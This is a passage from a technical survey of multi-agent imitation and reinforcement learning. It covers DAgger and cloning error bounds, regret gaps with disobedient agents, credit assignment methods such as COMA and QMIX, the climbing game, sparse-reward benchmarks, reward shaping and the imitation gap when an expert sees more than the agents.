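4. Add these labels to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The learner's actions determine which situations arise in an episode, and the expert only provides the labels. In an optional variant, the expert also takes control part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

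The improved guarantee depends on a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine letting the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes only who acts at that one step. If the learner disagrees with the expert at rate $e$ in situations of its own making, the change costs at most $u \times e$ on average. It takes $T$ such changes to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone, so

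$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,e$$

With 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and $u = 3$, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, in which case the bound is again $eT^2$. DAgger helps when mistakes can be repaired but the learner had no examples of how to repair them.

The two bounds use different error rates, so comparing them somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. A cloned policy only has to match the expert in situations the expert encounters. DAgger's policy also has to match the expert in all the awkward situations that earlier policies got into, so its $e$ may well be higher. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

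Far fewer rounds were enough in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart from game images, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Plain cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the data contained no example of getting over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's player also got stuck there, but it received labels for that position and learned to get free. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's player travelled roughly 3,000 units on average.

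*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard remedy, but the method requires an expert that can choose actions in situations the expert would never have got into. A planning program can do this, though it must plan again whenever the learner strays, while a stored set of demonstrations cannot. Even with a suitable expert, DAgger can fail, as it did in one multi-robot pathfinding experiment.

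A demonstrator who steers one robot at a time, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, can still provide some of this coverage. The teammates run their current policies, so the demonstrator has to react to their actual mistakes, and every policy is trained on the new data after each round. But the robot the person controls doesn't make its own policy's mistakes, so its data show how to handle teammates' mistakes better than how to recover from its own.

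Inverse reinforcement learning also lets the learner practise, without needing an expert to question. It looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and trains the learner on that reward in the environment. Error then grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically, but the learner must again search for good actions, which the labels had made unnecessary.

### When long tasks do no extra harm

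The quadratic bound assumes that the error rate per step doesn't depend on the length of the task. But longer demonstrations contain more labels, and a network that applies the same rule at every step learns from all of them. Newer analyses are therefore based on whole episodes.

Let $\delta$ be the probability that the team departs from the expert at any point in an episode, and suppose that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $R$. Episodes without a departure unfold just as the expert's would, so only the others can lose reward:

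$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; \delta R$$

The number of steps does not appear. The cloning loss also limits $\delta$ directly. If $\ell$ is that loss on new expert episodes, summed over all agents and all steps of an episode, then

$$\delta \;\le\; 1 - \exp(-\ell) \;\le\; \ell$$

Suppose the reward is 1 when the whole team succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is 0.05. The team's success rate is then at most 5 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000.

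The two bounds are consistent. If the team can earn one point at each step, then $R = T$, and $\delta$ is at most $eT$, so $\delta R$ is at most $eT^2$ again. The dispute is about whether the error per step or the error per episode stays constant as tasks get longer. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) summarises single-agent results in which the number of demonstrations does not depend on the length of the task. These results apply when the reward is sparse and the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step. If the expert's rule changed from step to step, a longer task would contain more to learn.

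Pathfinding with a central planner is fairly close to the favourable case, since success is a single yes or no and all robots can share one network. Team size still matters because the loss $\ell$ has a term for each robot, so each term must shrink as the team grows to keep $\ell$ from rising. The extra robots also provide more labels, but these partly repeat one another.

This analysis does not apply to robots with continuous controls, because a motor speed never matches the expert's exactly. Every episode then contains a departure, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound gives no useful limit. The result depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can double at every step even under an ordinary bound on supervised error, which is much faster than quadratic growth.

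*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked what happened after an error in policies that plan several actions at a time. Few situations were clearly stable, and errors commonly grew where their growth rate could be determined. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly by exposing the policy to deviations, because ordinary imitation should not be relied on to teach it.

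### When a partner departs from the expert's behaviour

All these bounds assume that every agent runs the copied policy. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when some agents do not. Their learner is a coordinator that recommends an action to each agent, like a navigation app advising drivers. It learns from records of an expert coordinator.

They compare two goals, closing the value gap and closing the regret gap. The value gap is how much worse the agents do under the learner than under the expert when all of them follow the advice. Closing it is easier, because the whole team can be treated as a single learner, and cloning the joint policy then has the familiar quadratic bound. The regret gap accounts for agents who may ignore the advice. Regret is the most any one agent could gain by doing so, and the regret gap is how much higher regret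 is under the learner than under the expert.

A learner can match the expert perfectly on the first measure and fail badly on the second. In Tang and colleagues' example, the expert always steers the agents down one path, and the learner copies every recommendation along it. If one agent disobeys at the start, the game moves to a situation the expert never visited. The learner can recommend anything there, and the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the game. Even unlimited demonstrations would not help, because none of them would contain that situation.

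Tang and colleagues give two algorithms that bring the regret gap down to linear growth in the length of the task, provided mistakes are recoverable. The first applies when the expert's records cover every situation, and gives more weight to the situations that disobedient agents would reach. The second applies when the expert can answer questions, and asks about those situations directly, as in DAgger. Both are idealised, because they loop over every possible way of disobeying.

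*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies how much data cloning needs when two players have exactly opposed interests and the expert strategies are best replies to each other. It measures failure by how much the players could gain by switching to best replies against the copied strategies. The data needed depends on a coverage ratio, which is how often such a switch leads to a situation divided by how often that situation appears in the demonstrations. The ratio is infinite if a switch leads to a situation that never appears in the demonstrations.

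*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with only three situations to show that no algorithm can avoid the problem without asking the expert further questions. Player 2 chooses between a safe situation and a contest that it would lose on average against expert play, so an expert player 2 always chooses the safe one. A learner that copies player 1 therefore never sees how to play the contest, and player 2 can enter it and win. Cloning is about as good as any method that learns from a fixed data set.

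Asking the expert questions removes the dependence on coverage. The best earlier method that did so without being given best replies trained an opponent to steer the game towards situations where the learner and the expert disagreed most, and asked the expert there. The number of questions it needed grew with the eighth power of the desired precision, so halving the permitted gap took 256 times as many. A newer method, MAIL-WARM, first practises reaching every situation and then asks the expert for labels. It needs 4 times as many questions to halve the gap, and no method can improve on that growth rate.

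A team with one shared reward is better off than these rivals because an agent that raises its own score by leaving the plan also raises everyone else's. A large regret gap therefore means that the team has missed an improvement, not that an opponent can exploit it. When all the agents run the cloned policy, they only need to match the expert's score, and the earlier bounds apply.

Partners can still depart from the plan because a wheel sticks, a person takes over one of the robots, or a teammate comes from a different training run. Suppose that in every demonstration robot A drives through a doorway while robot B waits. If A breaks down in the doorway, the expert would send B through another door, but a cloned B has only seen waiting succeed. The theorems about rivals do not quantify this loss, but the reasoning behind them still applies. Two experts who behave identically in every recorded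 situation and differently elsewhere produce the same data, so no method could tell from that data which one to copy.

### The expert's ceiling

Even perfect copying reproduces the expert's inefficiencies, because the cloning loss does not include the team's reward. The loss is lowest when the policy chooses each action as often as the expert does. If a planner makes robots wait three steps at a doorway where one would do, a network that waits one step has a higher loss, and training pushes it back towards three. More data from the same planner would only reinforce the unnecessary wait.

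A policy trained on labelled solutions can sometimes do slightly better than the expert it copies. If the expert takes the right action 95% of the time and slips at random otherwise, a policy that always picks the most likely action can leave out the slips. It will still copy mistakes the expert makes consistently, because they look the same as good behaviour in the data.

Most cloned teams stay somewhat below the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues note that noise at run time can still carry a team into situations no demonstration covered, and that the last gains in performance take the most demonstrations. These gains need so many because expert data contain few examples of the rare situations where the remaining errors occur. Zhang and colleagues therefore switch to the team reward for the last part of training. Teams that have outperformed their demonstrator have done so with the help of a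 second signal like this one.

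## Learning from a shared, sparse reward: exploration and credit

An expert's skill does not limit a team trained on a shared reward, but the team must earn some reward before it can learn anything. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a common benchmark simulation, the reward stays at zero until a robot has found a requested shelf and carried it to a workstation. Before any robot does this by luck, the score and the baseline are both 0, so the updates change nothing.

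### The odds of a first success

Suppose the three robots from the earlier example, with five options per move, need only four correct moves each instead of ten. If a single combination of moves succeeds, $N$ agents with $A$ actions each will find it by random play over $T$ steps with probability

$$A^{-NT} = 5^{-3 \times 4} = \frac{1}{244{,}140{,}625}$$

The team needs about 244 million attempts on average, or nearly a billion simulation steps, to succeed for the first time. A fourth robot would multiply that by 625. Yuan and colleagues say this exponential growth is why scaling to large teams is difficult.

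After the first success, the robots still have to search. Suppose each robot has a separate raw score for every option at every step, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1 and the baseline is 0. The update raises the probability of each of the 12 correct moves from 0.2 to about 0.216, but the chance of repeating the whole sequence is still only about 1 in 94 million.

Most of this search is needed because the robots share a score. If each robot had its own score, it would have to search only $5^4 = 625$ sequences, and all three could search at the same time. With one score for the team, all three must get their sequences right in the same episode, which gives the $625^3 \approx 244$ million combinations above.

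Real tasks are usually easier, because many combinations work. If two of the five options were good enough at every move, the odds would improve to about 1 in 60,000. Extra time often helps too. The formula makes longer tasks look harder because it assumes that every step has to be right, but a robot that wanders for 500 steps has many chances to bump into a shelf. In the warehouse, one robot can also deliver a shelf without help, so the first reward doesn't depend on all the robots at once.

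Some tasks lack that last advantage. In *Level-Based Foraging*, a grid game, each agent and food item has a level, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a task in which several rovers must observe a point of interest together, and the team reward arrives only at the end of the episode. If each rover independently has a 10% chance of being close enough at a given moment, the chance that three particular rovers are all close enough is only 0.1%.

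### Separating one agent's effect from its teammates'

A team that does earn rewards still has to work out which actions earned them. Suppose each of $n$ robots makes one choice, which adds 1 to the team reward if it is good and subtracts 1 if it is bad. Untrained robots choose well half the time, and each robot receives the total. A robot's own choice adds or subtracts 1, and its teammates' choices add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}$. To estimate the value of one of its choices with a standard error of 0.5, a robot has to try that choice $4(n-1)$ times, which is 16 trials in a team of 5 and 400 in a team of 101. With a correct label, it would need only one example, whatever the size of the team.

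Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version of this. They compared two ways to compute an agent's policy gradient. One weights the agent's action by the value of the joint action, which is what a centralised critic estimates. The other uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over everything its teammates might do. Both are correct on average, but the first is noisier, and the difference in variance is at most

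$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that any single agent's action can change the expected reward from its value under that agent's average behaviour, $B$ is the largest possible size of the gradient of the log-probability, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The excess can therefore grow in proportion to the number of teammates and to the square of $\epsilon$, so teammates whose exploration can greatly reduce the reward add the most noise.

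One remedy is to subtract a baseline that already contains the teammates' contributions. The algorithm COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) uses a counterfactual baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages over what agent $i$ might have done instead:

$$b_i = \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\; Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, a')$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate of the value of a joint action, and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except $i$. In the example with the good and bad choices, the teammates' total appears in both the score and the baseline, so it cancels and leaves exactly +1 or −1. Kuba and colleagues proved that this baseline removes the factor $n-1$ from the bound.

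The noise from the agent's own exploration remains. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the actions are worth 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, so the agent's update usually has a weight of −9.7 and occasionally one of 88.3. The variance of the update is 1,015. A baseline that gives the rare actions more influence reduces this to 673. When they added such a baseline to a standard policy-gradient method, the fluctuation in the size of the gradient fell by two thirds on one map of the video game StarCraft II. It fell by only 9% for a simulated running robot with six agents controlling its joints.

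These theorems assume an exact critic. In practice the critic is another network that has to learn from the same rewards, and COMA has done poorly in broad comparisons. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) ranked it among the weakest of nine algorithms and found that its counterfactual estimates were themselves very noisy.

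Value decomposition takes a different route. Each agent has a network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of its own actions, and training fits a combination of these estimates to the team reward. The simplest version, VDN, adds them up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

If the team earns 1 whenever robot A delivers a shelf, whatever robot B does, the sum of their estimates fits the data only when A's estimate for delivering is about 1 higher than its other estimates and B's estimates are all about the same. Each agent thus gets its own learning signal from the shared reward. QMIX replaces the sum with a small learned network, constrained so that the best joint action consists of each agent's individually best action. Each agent can then act alone at run time by picking the action it estimates highest.

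The condition also excludes some very simple games. In a two-player version of the lever game, the team earns 1 if the players pick different levers and 0 otherwise. Robohub's *Why do Policy Gradient Methods work so well in Cooperative MARL?* (2022) proves that value decomposition cannot represent these rewards. If player 1's estimates favour lever 1, every best joint action must put player 1 on lever 1, although the team would earn just as much if the players swapped levers. If neither player favours a lever, all four combinations get the same value, including the two that earn nothing. Policy gradient methods have no such restriction and can learn either solution.

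### Why learners choose the safe option

Some reward functions mislead learners even when the reward arrives at every step. The standard example is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the pair of actions they choose.

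| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both choose a. But early in training agent 2 is still exploring, and suppose it picks each action a third of the time. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, worked out what agent 1 then experiences:

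- action a averages $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33$;
- action b averages $(-30 + 7 + 6)/3 = -5.67$;
- action c averages $(0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67$.

The action that belongs to the best solution looks worst. Agent 2's averages also favour c, at 3.67.

In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the agents began by playing (c, c), for a reward of 5. Once agent 2 was reliably choosing c, agent 1 discovered that b earned 6. Agent 2 then found that b was its best reply, and the pair settled on (b, b), for a reward of 7. Neither agent can improve on this by changing alone, and an agent that tries action a while its partner plays b loses 37 points compared with playing b. If agent 2 plays only a or b, action a earns agent 1 more than b on average only when agent 2 chooses a more than 47% of the time.

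Letting agents watch each other helps surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw their partner's actions and learned a separate value for each pair of actions. These agents could discover that a better pair existed, but they still judged each of their own actions by averaging over what the partner usually did, and they performed much like agents that ignored their partner.

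A single label for each agent would solve the problem. An expert who can read the table would label a as the correct action for both agents, and each agent would learn from its own label regardless of what its partner does.

Without labels, the usual remedy is to make agents optimistic. In distributed Q-learning, an agent remembers the best reward it has received for an action and ignores worse ones, assuming that a low reward came from a partner's exploration. Hysteretic Q-learning is milder: agents learn quickly from better-than-expected rewards and slowly from worse ones. In recursive FMQ, an agent is optimistic about an action only to the extent that the action's best reward occurs often. Matignon and colleagues ran each method 500 times on the climbing game and on two versions with random rewards. The table gives the share of runs that ended at the best pair of actions.

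| | Fixed rewards | Some rewards random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Optimism fails when an agent cannot tell a lucky reward from one its partner helped produce. Suppose (b, b) gave a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average would still be 7, but an agent that kept only its best result for each action would value b at 14 and prefer it to a.

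Modern networks have the same problem. Papoudakis and colleagues trained nine deep reinforcement learning algorithms on a climbing game repeated for 25 rounds, where perfect play earns 275. Four of the nine scored exactly 175, or 7 per round, and none averaged more than 195. In a related game, where a miscoordinated choice lost the team 25 points or more, all nine earned about 2 of a possible 10 points per round.

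*QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game to test whether learners can escape a mediocre solution. In an experiment from *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents did best if both stood at position 2, but a partner's slip there lost them 10 points. Ordinary learners gathered at position 4, where the reward was lower but slips did less harm. Optimistic updates countered this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects such results to game theory, where researchers have long known that exploring learners tend to end up at the less risky of two equilibria even when their interests coincide. An equilibrium is a combination of actions that no agent can improve by changing its own action alone. On this view, optimistic methods choose a different equilibrium and are not better at learning in general. This fits the table above, where their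 advantage disappears when the assumption behind the choice is wrong.

### When every agent is learning at once

Exploration by one agent also disturbs what the others have learned. If each of $n$ agents independently takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, the probability that at least one does so at a given step is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is 23% for 5 agents and 64% for 20. An agent that adapts to a teammate's random actions will in turn disturb its teammates.

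The obvious response is to reduce exploration over time. Claus and Boutilier proved that if agents do this under suitable conditions, the probability that they are playing some equilibrium approaches 1. That equilibrium may be a poor one, though, and the less the agents explore, the longer they take to abandon a poor strategy. Matignon and colleagues found the schedule hard to set because changing a single parameter could turn a successful run into a failure.

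Reusing old data also causes problems. Algorithms such as independent Q-learning store past experience and train on it repeatedly, which reduces the simulation needed, but that experience reflects how an action worked out beside teammates who have since changed. Papoudakis and colleagues think this is why independent Q-learning did badly on tasks that needed close coordination. Labels from a fixed expert do not go out of date in this way.

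### Which algorithms learn, and after how long

Papoudakis and colleagues, who released the foraging and warehouse simulations, published an early comparison of training methods in 2020. On the smallest warehouse with four robots, MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with a centralised critic, scored 49 after 40 million steps. The value-decomposition methods VDN and QMIX scored below 1 after 4 million steps. Papoudakis and colleagues judged a tenth of the simulation to be fair for these methods because they reuse stored data. The researchers concluded that value decomposition needs fairly frequent rewards.

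Five years later, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 algorithms on harder versions of the foraging and warehouse tasks. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps on foraging and 40 million on the warehouse. The table shows eight algorithms' scores, averaged over five training runs. A foraging score of 1 means the team collected all the food, while warehouse scores rise with each delivery.

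| Algorithm | Approach | Foraging, 11×11 grid, 3 agents | Foraging, 30×30 grid, 7 agents | Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | Small warehouse, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | value decomposition | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| QPLEX | value decomposition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.73 | 0.94 |
| CDS | QPLEX plus encouragement to behave differently | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.37 | 4.11 |
| MAA2C | policy gradient, central critic | 0.00 | 0.71 | 6.87 | 1.38 |
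| MAPPO | policy gradient, central critic | 0.00 | 0.57 | 17.10 | 4.14 |
| HAPPO | policy gradient, separate networks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.07 | 9.69 |
| MAT-DEC | policy gradient, transformer network | 0.00 | 0.08 | 27.85 | 0.00 |
| COMA | policy gradient, counterfactual baseline | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

No algorithm did well on every task. On the 11-by-11 foraging task, QMIX scored 0.08 and none of the other ten algorithms scored above zero. MAA2C and MAPPO did better on the much larger grid with seven agents, perhaps because seven agents meet beside food by chance more often than three do. HAPPO and CDS were among the best in the warehouse but learned nothing on either foraging task. QPLEX's score of 11.73 is evidence against the earlier conclusion that value decomposition cannot handle sparse rewards.

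Averages also hide how erratic the training was. On a 9-by-9 foraging task, QPLEX scored 0.60 on average with a spread of 0.49, which suggests that some runs learned the task almost completely and others learned nothing. This is typical when learning depends on early luck.

Three algorithms designed to explore, which add curiosity bonuses, subgoals or rewards for individuality, did worse than the standard methods on most benchmarks. Two of them, EMC and MASER, use their own value estimates to guide exploration. Papadopoulos and colleagues think these estimates are misleading while the team hardly ever receives a positive reward.

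The worst results came from a cooking game. Three algorithms scored 280 or more after 40 million steps in a cramped kitchen, but no algorithm scored above 0.13 after 100 million steps in a ring-shaped kitchen, where two cooks have to get around each other.

Simulation steps take little computation, so these counts are more manageable than they sound. MAPPO's warehouse training took 12 hours on average on ordinary processors. Some methods need far more computation for the same number of steps. EMC, for example, took 19 days.

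The ranking of algorithms varies between studies. On the smallest two-robot warehouse, Papoudakis and colleagues found that IPPO, in which each agent learns with its own critic, scored 20.2 and QMIX 0.14. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports nearly the reverse on a similar task, with 3.25 for QMIX after at least 20 million steps and no more than 0.38 for IPPO. QMIX had a larger training budget this time, but IPPO's much lower score suggests differences in tuning or in the simulation. In the newer experiments, default settings produced no learning in 2 million steps. Another algorithm had needed only 30,000 steps on an easier game with frequent rewards, whereas the warehouse took more than 20 million. A claim that reward training works or fails on a sparse task therefore needs to include the training budget and settings.

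### Making the reward denser

If the three robots earned a point for every correct joint move, they could find the moves one at a time. Each takes about $5^3 = 125$ attempts, so four would take about 500 instead of 244 million, provided the team repeated what had worked. Adding such intermediate rewards, called reward shaping, is the most common response to sparse rewards. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), for example, gives a warehouse robot a bonus of 0.01 on the first step in which it holds a requested shelf, but still trains each agent for 20 million interactions.

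A careless bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. If robots earned points every time they picked up a shelf, they could pick one up and put it down all day. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in a measure of progress $\Phi$:

$$r^{\text{shape}} = \beta\,\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the move, and $\beta$ scales the added reward. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the shelf, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, a step towards the shelf adds 1 to the reward and a step back subtracts 1, so pacing back and forth adds nothing overall.

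Someone still has to choose $\Phi$, and the most useful hint may change during training. In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) use two language models for this. One reads summaries of the team's behaviour, such as failed attempts to collect food or too many agents chasing the same item, and diagnoses the problem. The other proposes new weights for six measures of progress, which include exploring the map, dividing up targets and being ready to collect together. The system then briefly trains copies of the team with and without each change, and keeps a change only if the changed copy does better than the unchanged one on the original sparse reward. On five foraging tasks, this improved results over sparse rewards alone, fixed shaping and shaping by a single language model. A fair count of samples should include the simulation steps used by the discarded copies. Because the measures of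 progress depend on a memory of past events, Wu and colleagues don't assume the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn the intermediate rewards from comparisons between whole episodes. They separate two credit problems: which moments of an episode mattered, and which agents did. Their method handles both in these steps:

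1. Take two episodes and mark the one with the higher final score as preferred.
2. Train a model of the reward at each step, so that the preferred episode tends to have the higher total. If the model's totals are 2 and 1, it gives the first episode a $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 73\%$ chance of being the better one.
3. Split the learned values into one part per agent with a weighted sum, as in value decomposition.
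4. Train a centralised critic on the team's values and each agent's policy on its own part.

In practice the method learns steps 2 and 3 together, using estimates of future reward to account for how actions change later situations. It outperformed strong existing methods on StarCraft battles and on simulated robot bodies whose joints are controlled by different agents. Under ideal conditions, the learned rewards lead to the same best policies as the true rewards.

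Comparing episodes by score adds no information beyond the scores themselves, however. If every episode ends with 0, the rule in step 1 still marks one of each pair as better, but the choice is arbitrary. Bui, Mai and Nguyen can also ask a language model to compare episodes by readable details, which could help before the first success. Like labels, this relies on an outside judge, but the judge only has to recognise the better attempt, not know the right action.

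Shaping can also address behaviour that barely affects the team score. In a task-allocation test in *Coordination Matters*, when several agents chose the same job, the nearest kept it and the others lost a turn. Penalising these clashes changed how the agents coordinated but hardly changed the task reward.

### Behaviour that no expert has shown

Through this searching, a team can learn tactics that were not in any labelled data. Robohub describes two StarCraft soldiers that learned to take turns firing at a stronger enemy, and simulated footballers that learned to keep passing among themselves. In these examples, each agent could see what the teammates before it had just chosen, which ordinary decentralised execution does not allow. Separate training runs may also settle on incompatible tactics.

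A team that trains on its own play also practises in the situations its mistakes create. DAgger covers those situations too, but its labels record what the expert would do, and when the expert is a central planner, it normally assumes that every robot will carry out its plan. A reward measures the result of what the robots actually do, including when they depart from such a plan.

Suppose that in the climbing game agent 2 has a faulty motor, and 30% of the time it takes one of the two actions it didn't intend, chosen at random. If both agents aim for a, the team earns $0.7 \times 11 + 0.15 \times (-30) + 0.15 \times 0 = 3.2$ on average. If both aim for c, it earns $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$. An expert who assumes perfect motors would still label a as correct, while a team trained on reward with the faulty motor would have good reason to stay with c.

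## When the expert sees more than the agents

A planner that sees the whole map can base its labels on things outside a robot's small window, such as a blocked corridor or a more distant robot's goal. The resulting loss in performance for a robot that learns from those labels is called the imitation gap. More demonstrations do not close it. DAgger doesn't either, because the planner can label every situation the robot gets into and still base those labels on something the robot cannot see.

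### Copying an average

If two situations produce the same observation, the student cannot tell them apart. Suppose the expert goes left in one and right in the other. The training data then contain one input with two different labels, and the cloning loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match how often each label occurs. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved this for any student network flexible enough to represent every policy that depends only on the observation $o$:

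$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid o)\; \pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $P(s \mid o)$ is how often the true situation is $s$ when the student observes $o$. The student learns the expert's behaviour averaged over the situations it cannot tell apart.

Their lighthouse example shows how bad an average can be. An agent starts in the middle of a line of cells numbered from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only $i$ cells on either side but remembers what it has seen. Its best plan is to pick a direction, walk until it sees the last cell, and turn round if the goal isn't there.

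A cloned student instead steps left or right at random until it sees an end of the line, because half the labels for its situation are "left" and half are "right". Once it sees an end, it knows where the goal is and the labels all agree, so it walks straight there.

A random walk takes $d^2$ steps on average to get $d$ cells from its start, so the cloned student needs about $(N-i)^2$ steps to see an end, while the best plan needs only $N-i$. After that, both need another $N$ steps on average, because reaching the goal takes $i$ steps if it is at the end they have seen and $2N-i$ if it is at the other.

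| | Average steps | $N=10$, $i=1$ | $N=50$, $i=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $N$ | 10 | 50 |
| Best plan for the student | $2N-i$ | 19 | 99 |
| Cloned student | $(N-i)^2+N$ | 91 | 2,451 |

Training will not move the student towards the better plan, because that plan has a higher cloning loss. Dithering, with left and right equally likely, gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per step. A student that walks right with probability 0.99 has a loss near zero when the goal is on the right and 4.6 when it is on the left, for an average of 2.3.

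The calculation assumes that the labels cover all situations evenly, including those where the agent has wandered back and forth. If the data came only from the expert's own walks, which never turn round, a student with memory would instead learn to choose a side at random and keep going in that direction. Half the time it would reach an end with no goal, and no demonstration would cover what to do there.

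### Moves the expert never needs

The best plan in the lighthouse example includes walking to one end just to look. When the goal is at the other end, each of those steps differs from the expert's label. An expert that already knows the answer has no reason to gather information, so its labels contain no examples of it.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows how imitating a better-informed expert can fail, using a variant of a classic problem. Behind one of two doors is gold, which gives a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger, which gives −100. The agent can listen first, for a reward of −1, and in the simplest version listening always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows where the gold is and opens that door at once. To an imitator, the expert seems to choose doors at random, so the imitator does the same and averages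 −45 before discounting. An agent that listened first would earn 9.

The labels also leave out the size of the rewards. They record that each door was right half the time, but not that opening the wrong door loses ten times as much reward as opening the right one earns. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that even unlimited data cannot, in general, prevent the losses that come from copying an expert who sees more than the student. They constructed one-step problems with two states, two observations and two actions, in which even a student that copies as well as possible loses almost $(1-\gamma)/4$ of the maximum reward. Here $\gamma$ measures how well observations distinguish the states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and is not the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss is about an eighth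 of the maximum.

The paper also gives a condition under which copying works. The student must be able to work out the exact state from its first observation, and each later state from the previous state, its own last action and its new observation. The data and computation needed then grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. A robot that knows the map and its starting cell, and whose moves never fail, can track its position this way. The lighthouse student fails the condition at the first step because nothing it sees reveals where the goal is. Pathfinding robots often fail it too, because a robot can't tell the goals of robots outside its observation window.

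A reward can teach an agent to look, because it depends on the results of the agent's moves, not on whether they match the expert's. If the agent loses one point for each step in the lighthouse, it scores better on average by walking in one direction than by repeatedly changing direction, so a policy gradient will favour the steady walk. The agent still has to try the steady walk first, and sparse rewards make that unlikely.

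Weihs and colleagues tested this on small grid tasks, some of which they designed to have a large imitation gap. In one, the agent must cross a grid of deadly lava in the dark. It can switch on the lights, but the expert takes the shortest path either way and never touches the switch. In another, the agent chooses among four doors. The first opens with a fixed ten-symbol code (59,049 possibilities) and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the expert knows which door has the positive reward. A perfect imitator opens one of those three at random and averages −0.67, while the best strategy without the expert's knowledge is to learn the code.

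Each score below estimates the best result from ten random choices of training settings. The last column shows ADVISOR, Weihs and colleagues' own method.

| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Simple mixtures of both | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, lights always on | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava, switch turns lights on for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lava, switch works for one step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
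| Four doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |

Imitation solved the ordinary lava task but failed when the agent had to find the switch. Training on reward alone failed on every task because the agent almost never reached the goal or found the right code by chance.

### Restricting the expert, or ignoring it

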